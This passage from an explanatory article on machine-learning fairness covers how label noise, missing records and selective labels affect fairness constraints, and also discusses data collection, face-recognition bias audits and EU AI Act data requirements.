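(1 − η)(1 − ν) < ½ when positive labels become negative.

When η = 0.1, the first fault has this effect only if fewer than one in nine positive records survive. The second fault, relabelling, has it whenever ν is above 0.44. Relabelling does more harm because each changed label removes a positive example and adds a negative one.

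Suppose an employer has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The best classifier selects half of each group, and η is 0.1. Assessors wrongly record half of group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable, so ν is 0.5. The best classifier selects 100 people from group B, of whom 90 are suitable, but the records show only 45 as suitable.

| Model | Errors according to the records | True errors |
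|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 140 | 100 |
| Same decisions for group A, rejects all of group B | 130 | 180 |
| Rejects everyone | 450 | 500 |

Ordinary training picks the second model, which has the fewest recorded errors but 80 more true errors than the best classifier.

### Why equal opportunity can undo the damage

The second model violates equal opportunity because its true positive rate is 90% in group A and zero in group B. To satisfy the constraint, a model that rejects all of group B must also reject all of group A, which raises its recorded errors to 450. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint, because the assessors' mistakes are equally common among the suitable applicants it selects and those it rejects. It selects 45 of the 50 people in group B recorded as suitable, or 90%, the same as in group A. Training therefore picks the best classifier without an estimate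 of ν.

Whether other constraints work depends on which measured rates the fault changes. The table shows the best classifier's rates according to the records.

| | Share flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Group B, correct records | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Group B, half of the positive records missing | 37% | 90% | 10% |
| Group B, half of the positive labels changed | 50% | 90% | 37% |

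Equalized odds works when positive records are missing but fails when labels are wrong. In the last row, the best classifier selects 55 of the 150 people recorded as unsuitable, and most of those selections are correct. These all count as false positives under equalized odds, so the constraint excludes the classifier.

Demographic parity fails when records are missing, because the best classifier then seems, in the data, to flag too few people in group B. Blum and Stangl write that it also fails when labels are wrong, but wrong labels do not change the share of people a classifier flags. In the hiring example, demographic parity allows the best classifier and excludes the model that rejects only group B, so it also recovers the best classifier. This calculation is consistent with a later theorem in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024).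 For missing records, however, the theorem defines parity over everyone, including people absent from the data, so a developer could not measure it.

#### The exact conditions

Equal opportunity can also cope with both faults at once, a case in which reweighting can fail. Let *r* be group B's share of the population. Suppose its positive records survive with probability β₊ and its negative ones with probability β₋, and that a share ν of the surviving positives then become negative. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

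(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first condition means that, with both groups counted together, recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among the people the best classifier flags. The second means that recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among those it rejects. In the hiring example, the flagged group has 405 recorded positives and 95 recorded negatives, and the rejected group has 455 recorded negatives and 45 recorded positives.

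The proof shows that only three models can have the fewest recorded errors under equal opportunity: the best classifier, one that flags everyone, and one that flags no one. The first condition rules out the model that flags no one, and the second rules out the model that flags everyone. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both conditions hold no matter how many positives are missing or relabelled, as long as some remain.

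### What if the groups really differ?

The result depends on equal base rates, meaning that the outcome is equally common in both groups. Suppose η is 0.1 and the records are perfect, but the best classifier flags 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Its true positive rate is 90% in group A and 75% in group B. Equal opportunity therefore excludes this classifier, and training produces a less accurate one.

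The records alone cannot show whether the true base rates are equal, so a developer needs outside evidence. Blum and Stangl mention evidence that some crimes are about equally common in groups with very different arrest rates.

The theorem also requires the missing or wrong records to be a random sample of group B's positives. If all 50 wrong labels in the hiring example belonged to people the best classifier selects, that classifier would find only 40 of the 50 recorded positives in group B. Its measured true positive rate would be 80%, and the equal opportunity constraint would exclude it.

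#### Less tidy populations

Sharma and Deshpande relaxed some of the other assumptions. They proved that η can vary from person to person if it stays below some limit under one half and the base rates remain equal. The same two conditions then apply, with the limit replacing η.

They also consider populations where many people have close to a 50% chance of the outcome, and compare the trained model with a classifier that may decline to decide doubtful cases. If this classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, the model trained on the flawed data gives the same answers for those cases under the same conditions, though it can still be wrong about the doubtful ones.

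A third result covers any family of models, including simple ones that cannot express the best possible rule. It assumes that the most accurate model in the family satisfies equal opportunity and would remain the most accurate if everyone's probabilities changed slightly. If the tolerance for such changes is 5% and group B makes up 20% of the population, up to a quarter of group B's positives can be mislabeled when no records are missing. But if records are missing, positive and negative ones must remain in the data at rates within 5% of each other, a much stricter condition than in the original theorem.

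#### How much data does recovery take?

These theorems all assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on finite data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They generated artificial records, added faults to the training set, and compared the resulting predictions with the original labels. They imposed equalized odds, which should also recover the best classifier when positive records are missing.

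Recovering the best classifier took a considerable amount of data, even for simple regression models. In smaller data sets with little or moderate under-representation, the constrained model came no closer to the best classifier than an unconstrained one. The constrained model also did poorly with the other faults introduced into the data. It provably cannot recover the best classifier when base rates differ between groups or labels are wrong more often in one group, because the best classifier then violates equalized odds.

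Their tool also shows why developers should not judge such a repair on the flawed data. In one demonstration, the repair removed correlations between group membership and the other features. As the researchers introduced more bias, accuracy seemed to improve on the flawed data, but it did not improve significantly when measured against the original labels.

A model can also satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports this for neural networks trained on the COMPAS data with several fairness methods. The difference in fairness between training and new data was larger when there were fewer training examples. A small group's measured true positive rate may depend on only a few dozen people, so a network can match it to the other group's rate partly by fitting chance patterns.

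### When past decisions chose the records

The theorem assumes that positives go missing at random. Selective labels can break that assumption, for example when a lender has held some groups to a stricter standard than others. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied models adjusted for fairness on such records. They use the term "residual unfairness" for the gap between groups that remains in the whole population after the adjustment.

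Suppose applicants who would repay have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The lender used to accept applicants with scores above 40 in group A and above 60 in group B. A developer now chooses new cut-offs so that the model accepts half of the recorded repayers in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded repayers, per 100 who would repay | 60 | 40 |
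| New cut-off | 70 | 80 |
| Share of recorded repayers accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all repayers accepted | 30% | 20% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity on the records but accepts group A's reliable applicants one and a half times as often as group B's. The lender used to demand higher scores from group B, so its recorded members have unusually high scores, and a cut-off that accepts half of them is also high. Kallus and Zhou prove that a supposedly fair model can reproduce the earlier prejudice in this way.

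The effect depends on how the lender selected people. If it had chosen at random within each group, accepting 60% of group A's repayers and 40% of group B's, equal rates in the records would have meant equal rates among everyone who would repay. Kallus and Zhou derive criteria for when residual unfairness occurs. Its size also varies. In the New York bail data, leaving out detained defendants hid only a small part of the racial gap.

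### Fairer because everyone does worse

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that when predictions for the worse-served group cannot be improved, the only way to equalise errors is to make predictions less accurate for the other groups. This is called levelling down, and it is largely how Tomar's equalized-odds thresholds narrowed gaps. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* also cites studies that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for faults in existing data. The size of a gap alone does not show whether it was narrowed by levelling down or by improving accuracy.

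In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared fairness methods on the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues also used, averaging results over 13 attributes of the people shown. The methods included oversampling, penalties for unequal errors, and training a network to hide a person's sex. The result was worse than ordinary levelling down, because every existing method they tested was less accurate than a standard network for both men and women. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more for the better-served sex.

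One proposed explanation is that a large network can fit almost every training photograph, so it already satisfies equal opportunity on those photographs. The remaining gap appears only on new photographs and comes mainly from variance, so a constraint on the training data cannot move errors from one group to the other. But making predictions worse can also narrow the gap. For example, flagging people at random satisfies equalized odds.

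Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy in the worst-served group. They also tried adding artificial photographs to the training data, using an image generator to blend real ones. In one experiment, they divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they had the attribute the network was predicting. Adding photographs for whichever group had the lowest accuracy raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

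In another experiment, with 10,000 training photographs and two groups, the same method raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected a model that was slightly more accurate for both groups. Accuracy in the worst group is also not enough alone, since it can rise while the model misses more people with the outcome.

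### Removing information about the group

Some methods try to remove information about which group a person belongs to from a network's representation. A model that cannot distinguish women from men, for instance, cannot learn to treat them differently. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this can create new unfairness when the outcome is more common in one group.

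If representations have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too, so the model satisfies demographic parity. That limits its accuracy, because the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates. For example, if 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, the error rates must total at least 20 percentage points, and all of those errors could fall on one group.

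The alternative is to remove group information only among people with the same label. Ill patients from both groups then have similar representations, and so do healthy ones, but the share of ill patients can still differ between the groups. This leads to equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

The researchers tested both approaches on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. To make outcome rates differ more between the groups, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. The table shows some of the results, with gaps as fractions.

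| Data and method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch data, group information removed | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch data, removed within each label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Adult, ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, group information removed | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, removed within each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
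| COMPAS, ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, group information removed | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS, removed within each label | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the Dutch data, complete removal nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap but made the equalized odds gap six times as large. In COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, however, it narrowed the equalized odds gap. The removal was actually incomplete in the X-ray tasks, because a separate model could still predict a patient's group from the representation with an AUC of more than 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their removal was also incomplete, since removing *some* unnecessary group information can help.

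Removing information within each label worked better in most of the data sets, but it also has drawbacks. If ill patients in one group are sicker than those in the other, the method may give the same representation to patients who need different care. It generally conflicts with calibration in each group. It also relies on the recorded labels, so if many of group B's patients recorded as healthy are really ill, the method will make them look like group A's truly healthy patients.

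*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues more generally that withholding information from a model can only make its predictions worse, unless that information is misleading and the misleading pattern will be absent when people use the model. Held-out records from the same source contain the same pattern, so a developer who tests on them should expect to see no benefit from withholding it, even if one exists.

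### When errors can follow any pattern

The recovery theorems assume a particular kind of fault. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) examines what a developer can guarantee without knowing the kind of fault. It assumes that a randomly chosen share α of the records may be wrong in any way, including in their features, labels and group membership, whether through tampering or honest mistakes.

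Small groups are the most exposed. If 1% of 10,000 records are wrong, that is 100 records. Spread over a group of 5,000 they matter little, but they could make up half the records of a group of 200. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, for any learning method, there are prediction problems in which the model is at least 50% likely to have a demographic parity gap that exceeds the best available model's by

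α / (2*P*(1 − *P*)(1 − α))

or more, up to a maximum of 1, where *P* is the smaller group's share of the population. With 1% of the records wrong, the formula gives these values.

| Smaller group's share of the population | Unavoidable extra gap in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 points |
| 2% | 26 points |
| 1% | 51 points |

For equal opportunity, the limit depends on the share of the population that both belongs to the smaller group and has the outcome. If the group makes up 10% of the population and 10% of its members have the outcome, the extra gap can be 51 points instead of 6.

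More data does not help, because errors can make the records from two different populations identical, and a model that is right for one population will then be wrong for the other. Konstantinov and Lampert also constructed cases in which the model is as accurate as possible but still less fair than it could be. They found learning methods that match these limits up to a constant factor, so the limits are not overly pessimistic.

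These results are still worst cases, which the researchers built from special populations and small sets of candidate models. The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In the hiring example, 5% of records were wrong, yet requiring equal opportunity recovered the best classifier exactly. In some other problem with groups of the same size, the worst pattern of errors in 5% of records could leave an extra equal opportunity gap of 26 points.

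#### What random decisions can save

A fairness constraint can make errors in the data more harmful, because distorted rates in a small group also change the decisions for everyone else. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* that making some decisions at random can limit the loss of accuracy. For a chosen share of people in each group, their classifier replaces the model's prediction with a random decision that flags each person with a fixed probability.

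Under demographic parity, changing some of the model's decisions to meet the constraint keeps the loss of accuracy roughly proportional to α, the share of records that are wrong. No method can do better than this, even without a constraint. If 1% of records are wrong, the measured share flagged in a group that makes up 10% of the population can change by up to about 9 percentage points. Correcting for this changes decisions for about 9% of the group, which is less than 1% of the population. In a smaller group, the measured share can change more, but the correction affects fewer people.

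Equal opportunity can reduce accuracy more, by up to the order of √α, where α is the share of wrong records. Ignoring constant factors, 1% of wrong records could lower accuracy by 10 percentage points instead of 1. The loss is larger because a high true positive rate is hard to raise by flagging more people at random. To go from 90% to 95% this way, a classifier would have to flag half of the people it would otherwise have rejected, most of whom may not have the outcome.

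Under equalized odds, a model can lose much of its accuracy even if it is allowed to make decisions partly at random. If one group is small enough, a few wrong records can make that group's outcomes look impossible to predict better than chance. The constraint then requires equally poor predictions for the larger group. The loss can stay large even as the share of wrong records falls, if the small group shrinks too.

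These guarantees concern overall accuracy. The classifier of Blum and colleagues satisfies the constraint on the flawed records but may still be unfair in the real population. A classifier can also be accurate overall but inaccurate for a very small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a classifier could decide every case in that group at random and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

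## When does collecting new data work, and what should be collected?

Developers can supply information missing from their records by collecting the right kind of new data. Reweighting and fairness constraints cannot do this because they use only what the records already contain.

| Fault | What to collect | A small test first |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | More people from the group, including its missing types | Draw a learning curve from a pilot sample |
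| Uninformative features | A better measurement of the same people | Measure a few hundred people and see whether errors fall in the worse-served group |
| A bad proxy label | An outcome closer to the target | Train a model on each candidate label and compare whom they flag |
| Wrong labels | Fresh labels from a more reliable source | Re-examine a random sample |
| Selective labels | Outcomes for people the institution usually turns away | Approve or test a few of them at random |

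In Chen and colleagues' decomposition of error, collecting data on more people reduces variance and collecting better features reduces irreducible error, so one cannot replace the other. Sometimes the missing data are already on file. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues could change the label from cost to chronic conditions without examining any new patients.

Like Zietlow and colleagues' artificial photographs, a new feature can make predictions more accurate for both groups and still widen the gap between them.

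### Would more people help?

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training data grow. Suppose a hospital has 2,500 records from group B. It keeps 500 for testing and trains models on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the rest, along with the same group A records each time. Repeating this with different random draws reduces the effect of chance. The table shows what two hospitals might find.

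| Training records from group B | Error in group B, first hospital | Error in group B, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30.0% | 24.1% |
| 500 | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 19.7% | 21.8% |

With 1,000 records the two models are equally accurate, so a single test at that size would not reveal the difference between the hospitals. At the first hospital, successive doublings of the records reduce the error by 4.7, 3.3 and 2.3 points, and each reduction is about 0.7 times the one before. If that pattern continued, the remaining reductions would add up to 2.3 × 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 5.4 points, and the error would level off near 14%. At the second hospital, adding records barely reduces the error, so the money would be better spent on features or labels.

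These forecasts are rough. With 500 test patients, an error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the last drop in error at the first hospital. Testing every model on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but Rolf and colleagues' pilot samples still gave very different recommendations for larger data sets. A learning curve also shows only the effect of adding more records of the same kind, so if nobody in the pilot sample is over 75, it gives no information about older patients.

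Few researchers test whether more data would help. The systematic review *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires withholding some data or acquiring more, but case studies usually train on all the data available. One method it reviews, Slice Tuner, uses learning curves to divide a collection budget among groups.

### Approving a few people at random

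A bank can lend to some rejected applicants to find out whether they would repay, which no learning curve can show. In the earlier example, a bank approved 200 of 1,000 applicants from group B, and 20 defaulted, so the default rate for all 1,000 could have been anywhere from 2% to 82%. Suppose the bank also approves 80 of the 800 rejected applicants by lottery, and 16 of them default. The estimated default rate among rejected applicants is then 20%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The estimate for the whole group becomes 18%, with a range of roughly 11% to 25%.

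In training, each of the 80 applicants chosen by lottery gets a weight of 10 to represent ten rejected applicants. This works even if the loan officer had reasons that weren't recorded in the files, because selection by lottery didn't depend on those reasons.

The bank loses money on the 16 defaults, and the borrowers are left with debts they cannot pay and worse credit records. Smaller loans limit the harm to both. The bank can also give applicants just below its cut-off a 20% chance of a loan and those far below it a 2% chance, then weight their results by 5 and 50, though such large weights make the estimate less precise. Hospitals and courts have less freedom to experiment. A hospital could offer a scan to randomly chosen patients, but it could hardly justify threading a tube into their hearts just to improve its data.

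*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi et al., 2019) uses data from a lender that accepted 1,967 applicants at random, without scoring them. Of these, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way, so the lender's ordinary records made applicants look much safer than they were. The experiment also led to about 530 more defaults than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

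Random testing can also reveal unfairness between groups. The US tax authority audits a random sample of tax returns to learn how much people underpay. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn and colleagues estimated that black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns, and found that selecting the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for black taxpayers. The drawback of random audits is that people have to document their returns even though nobody suspects them.

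### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Two existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a program could do well on them and still fail on darker-skinned faces. The researchers therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions of the programs and on programs from two more companies. The table shows the error rates.

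| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The three companies in the first audit reduced their errors on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points without becoming less accurate for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, had high error rates. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error rates earlier.

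New data probably contributed to the improvement. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had expanded its training data, but it had also improved the classifier. Separating the two effects would require training the old classifier on the new images, which outsiders cannot do without the company's training set. The re-audit also used the same photographs as the first audit, so it does not show how well the improvement carried over to other faces.

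Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs balanced by race, and found that models trained on it were more accurate for non-white faces than models trained on mostly white collections. The collections also differed in other ways, so racial balance may not explain all of the improvement, but outsiders can inspect the training images because the data sets are public.

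#### Matching faces

Face recognition proper is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, reported in 2019 that the rates of false positives, or matches between two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates at which programs missed true matches often differed by a factor of less than 3.

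American face recognition programs had high false positive rates for Asian faces, but some programs from Asian countries showed no dramatic difference in these rates between Asian and white faces. NIST considered this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, but it had not studied what caused the results.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer test in which programs use photographs of 654,431 people to search a database of 349,746 people. Only some of the people photographed are in the database. In one example, the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, it is about 19 times as high for West African women.

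The make-up of the database distorts these ratios, because each additional person from a group is another chance for a false match. The database held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each false positive rate by the size of the group gives ratios of about 60 and 50, respectively. For another program, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, even without this adjustment.

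NIST attributes the gaps in false positive rates to training data that lack diversity and to developers who don't train their programs to equalise the rates. Some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019, but the leading programs still generally make more errors for some groups. Missed matches often result from poor photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of underexposed photographs of dark skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. In these cases, better photography would probably help more than new training images.

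#### The British police database

British police search a national database about 25,000 times a month for faces from sources such as CCTV and mobile phones. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says the ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software independently. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, in a test at a lower setting of the software, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. At that setting, the rate was 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women, so comparing by race alone would have hidden the worst result.

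A news report in the AI Incident Database says the Home Office has since bought a new program, which the ministry says has "no statistically significant" bias. That could mean the gaps are small or the test was too small to detect them. Buying another program may be the only remedy for a user who cannot change the training data.

Raising the matching threshold reduces false positives without any new data, but it produces fewer candidates. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully opposed a measure to reduce the bias after complaining that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Nobody told the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, about the bias until late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology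 report* (2025).

### Costs and objections

Collecting more varied data can harm the people it is supposed to help. In 2019 IBM released about a million photographs of faces to help make face recognition fairer, and NBC News reported that they came from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. The same year, the New York Daily News reported that contractors for Google had sought out people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards for face scans. Asking for informed consent takes longer, and it can also skew the sample, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

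A group may also have good reasons not to want more accurate predictions. Better data can bring a group more help from a care programme, but in police software it can make the group's members easier to track. People can misuse even accurate results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police identified him from a grainy photograph.

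To find out which groups the data covers poorly, developers usually need sensitive information about people, such as their race, which others could steal or use against them. Developers can reduce this risk by recording the information only for a test sample, but they then cannot use it to balance the training data.

New records can also contain the same errors as the old ones. In the earlier example, where doctors miss a quarter of group B's cases, the estimated disease rate would stay at about 15% instead of 20%, however many new records those doctors supplied. Carefully examining 500 randomly chosen patients from group B would give an estimate centred on the correct 20%, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

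### Which remedies do researchers test?

Deck and colleagues found 41 studies of how changes to data could make models fairer. Of these, 35 reworked existing data, for example by reweighting, removing or synthesising records, and only six looked at collecting more data. None combined the two approaches. Five of the six were about collecting data on more people. The sixth was about collecting more features and labels, but it offered no method for deciding which ones to collect.

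Deck and colleagues think collection is rarer because it takes more resources and its benefits are hard to predict. But their method may exaggerate the imbalance, because their search terms included preprocessing and feature engineering but not data collection, and they excluded studies without preprocessing. The review also counts how often researchers study a remedy, not how well it works. Still, the shortage of work on collecting labels is striking, since Ceccon and colleagues' experiments suggest that wrong labels often do more harm than people missing from the data.

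### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and police use. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The Commission's non-binding summary omits these qualifications and describes the requirement as representative data that are free of errors.

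Developers must state what they assume the data measure and represent, so they should have to justify using a proxy label. They must identify gaps in the data and how to address them. They must also look for and reduce biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in predictive policing. The article does not set a minimum number of people per group or choose between definitions of fairness.

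*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. These rules cover data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and record why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who wants to repeat a bias test a year later may therefore have to collect the data again.

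Article 4a also lets organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, process sensitive data under the same conditions, but it does not require them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so developers can begin checking their data now. The amendment postponed Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
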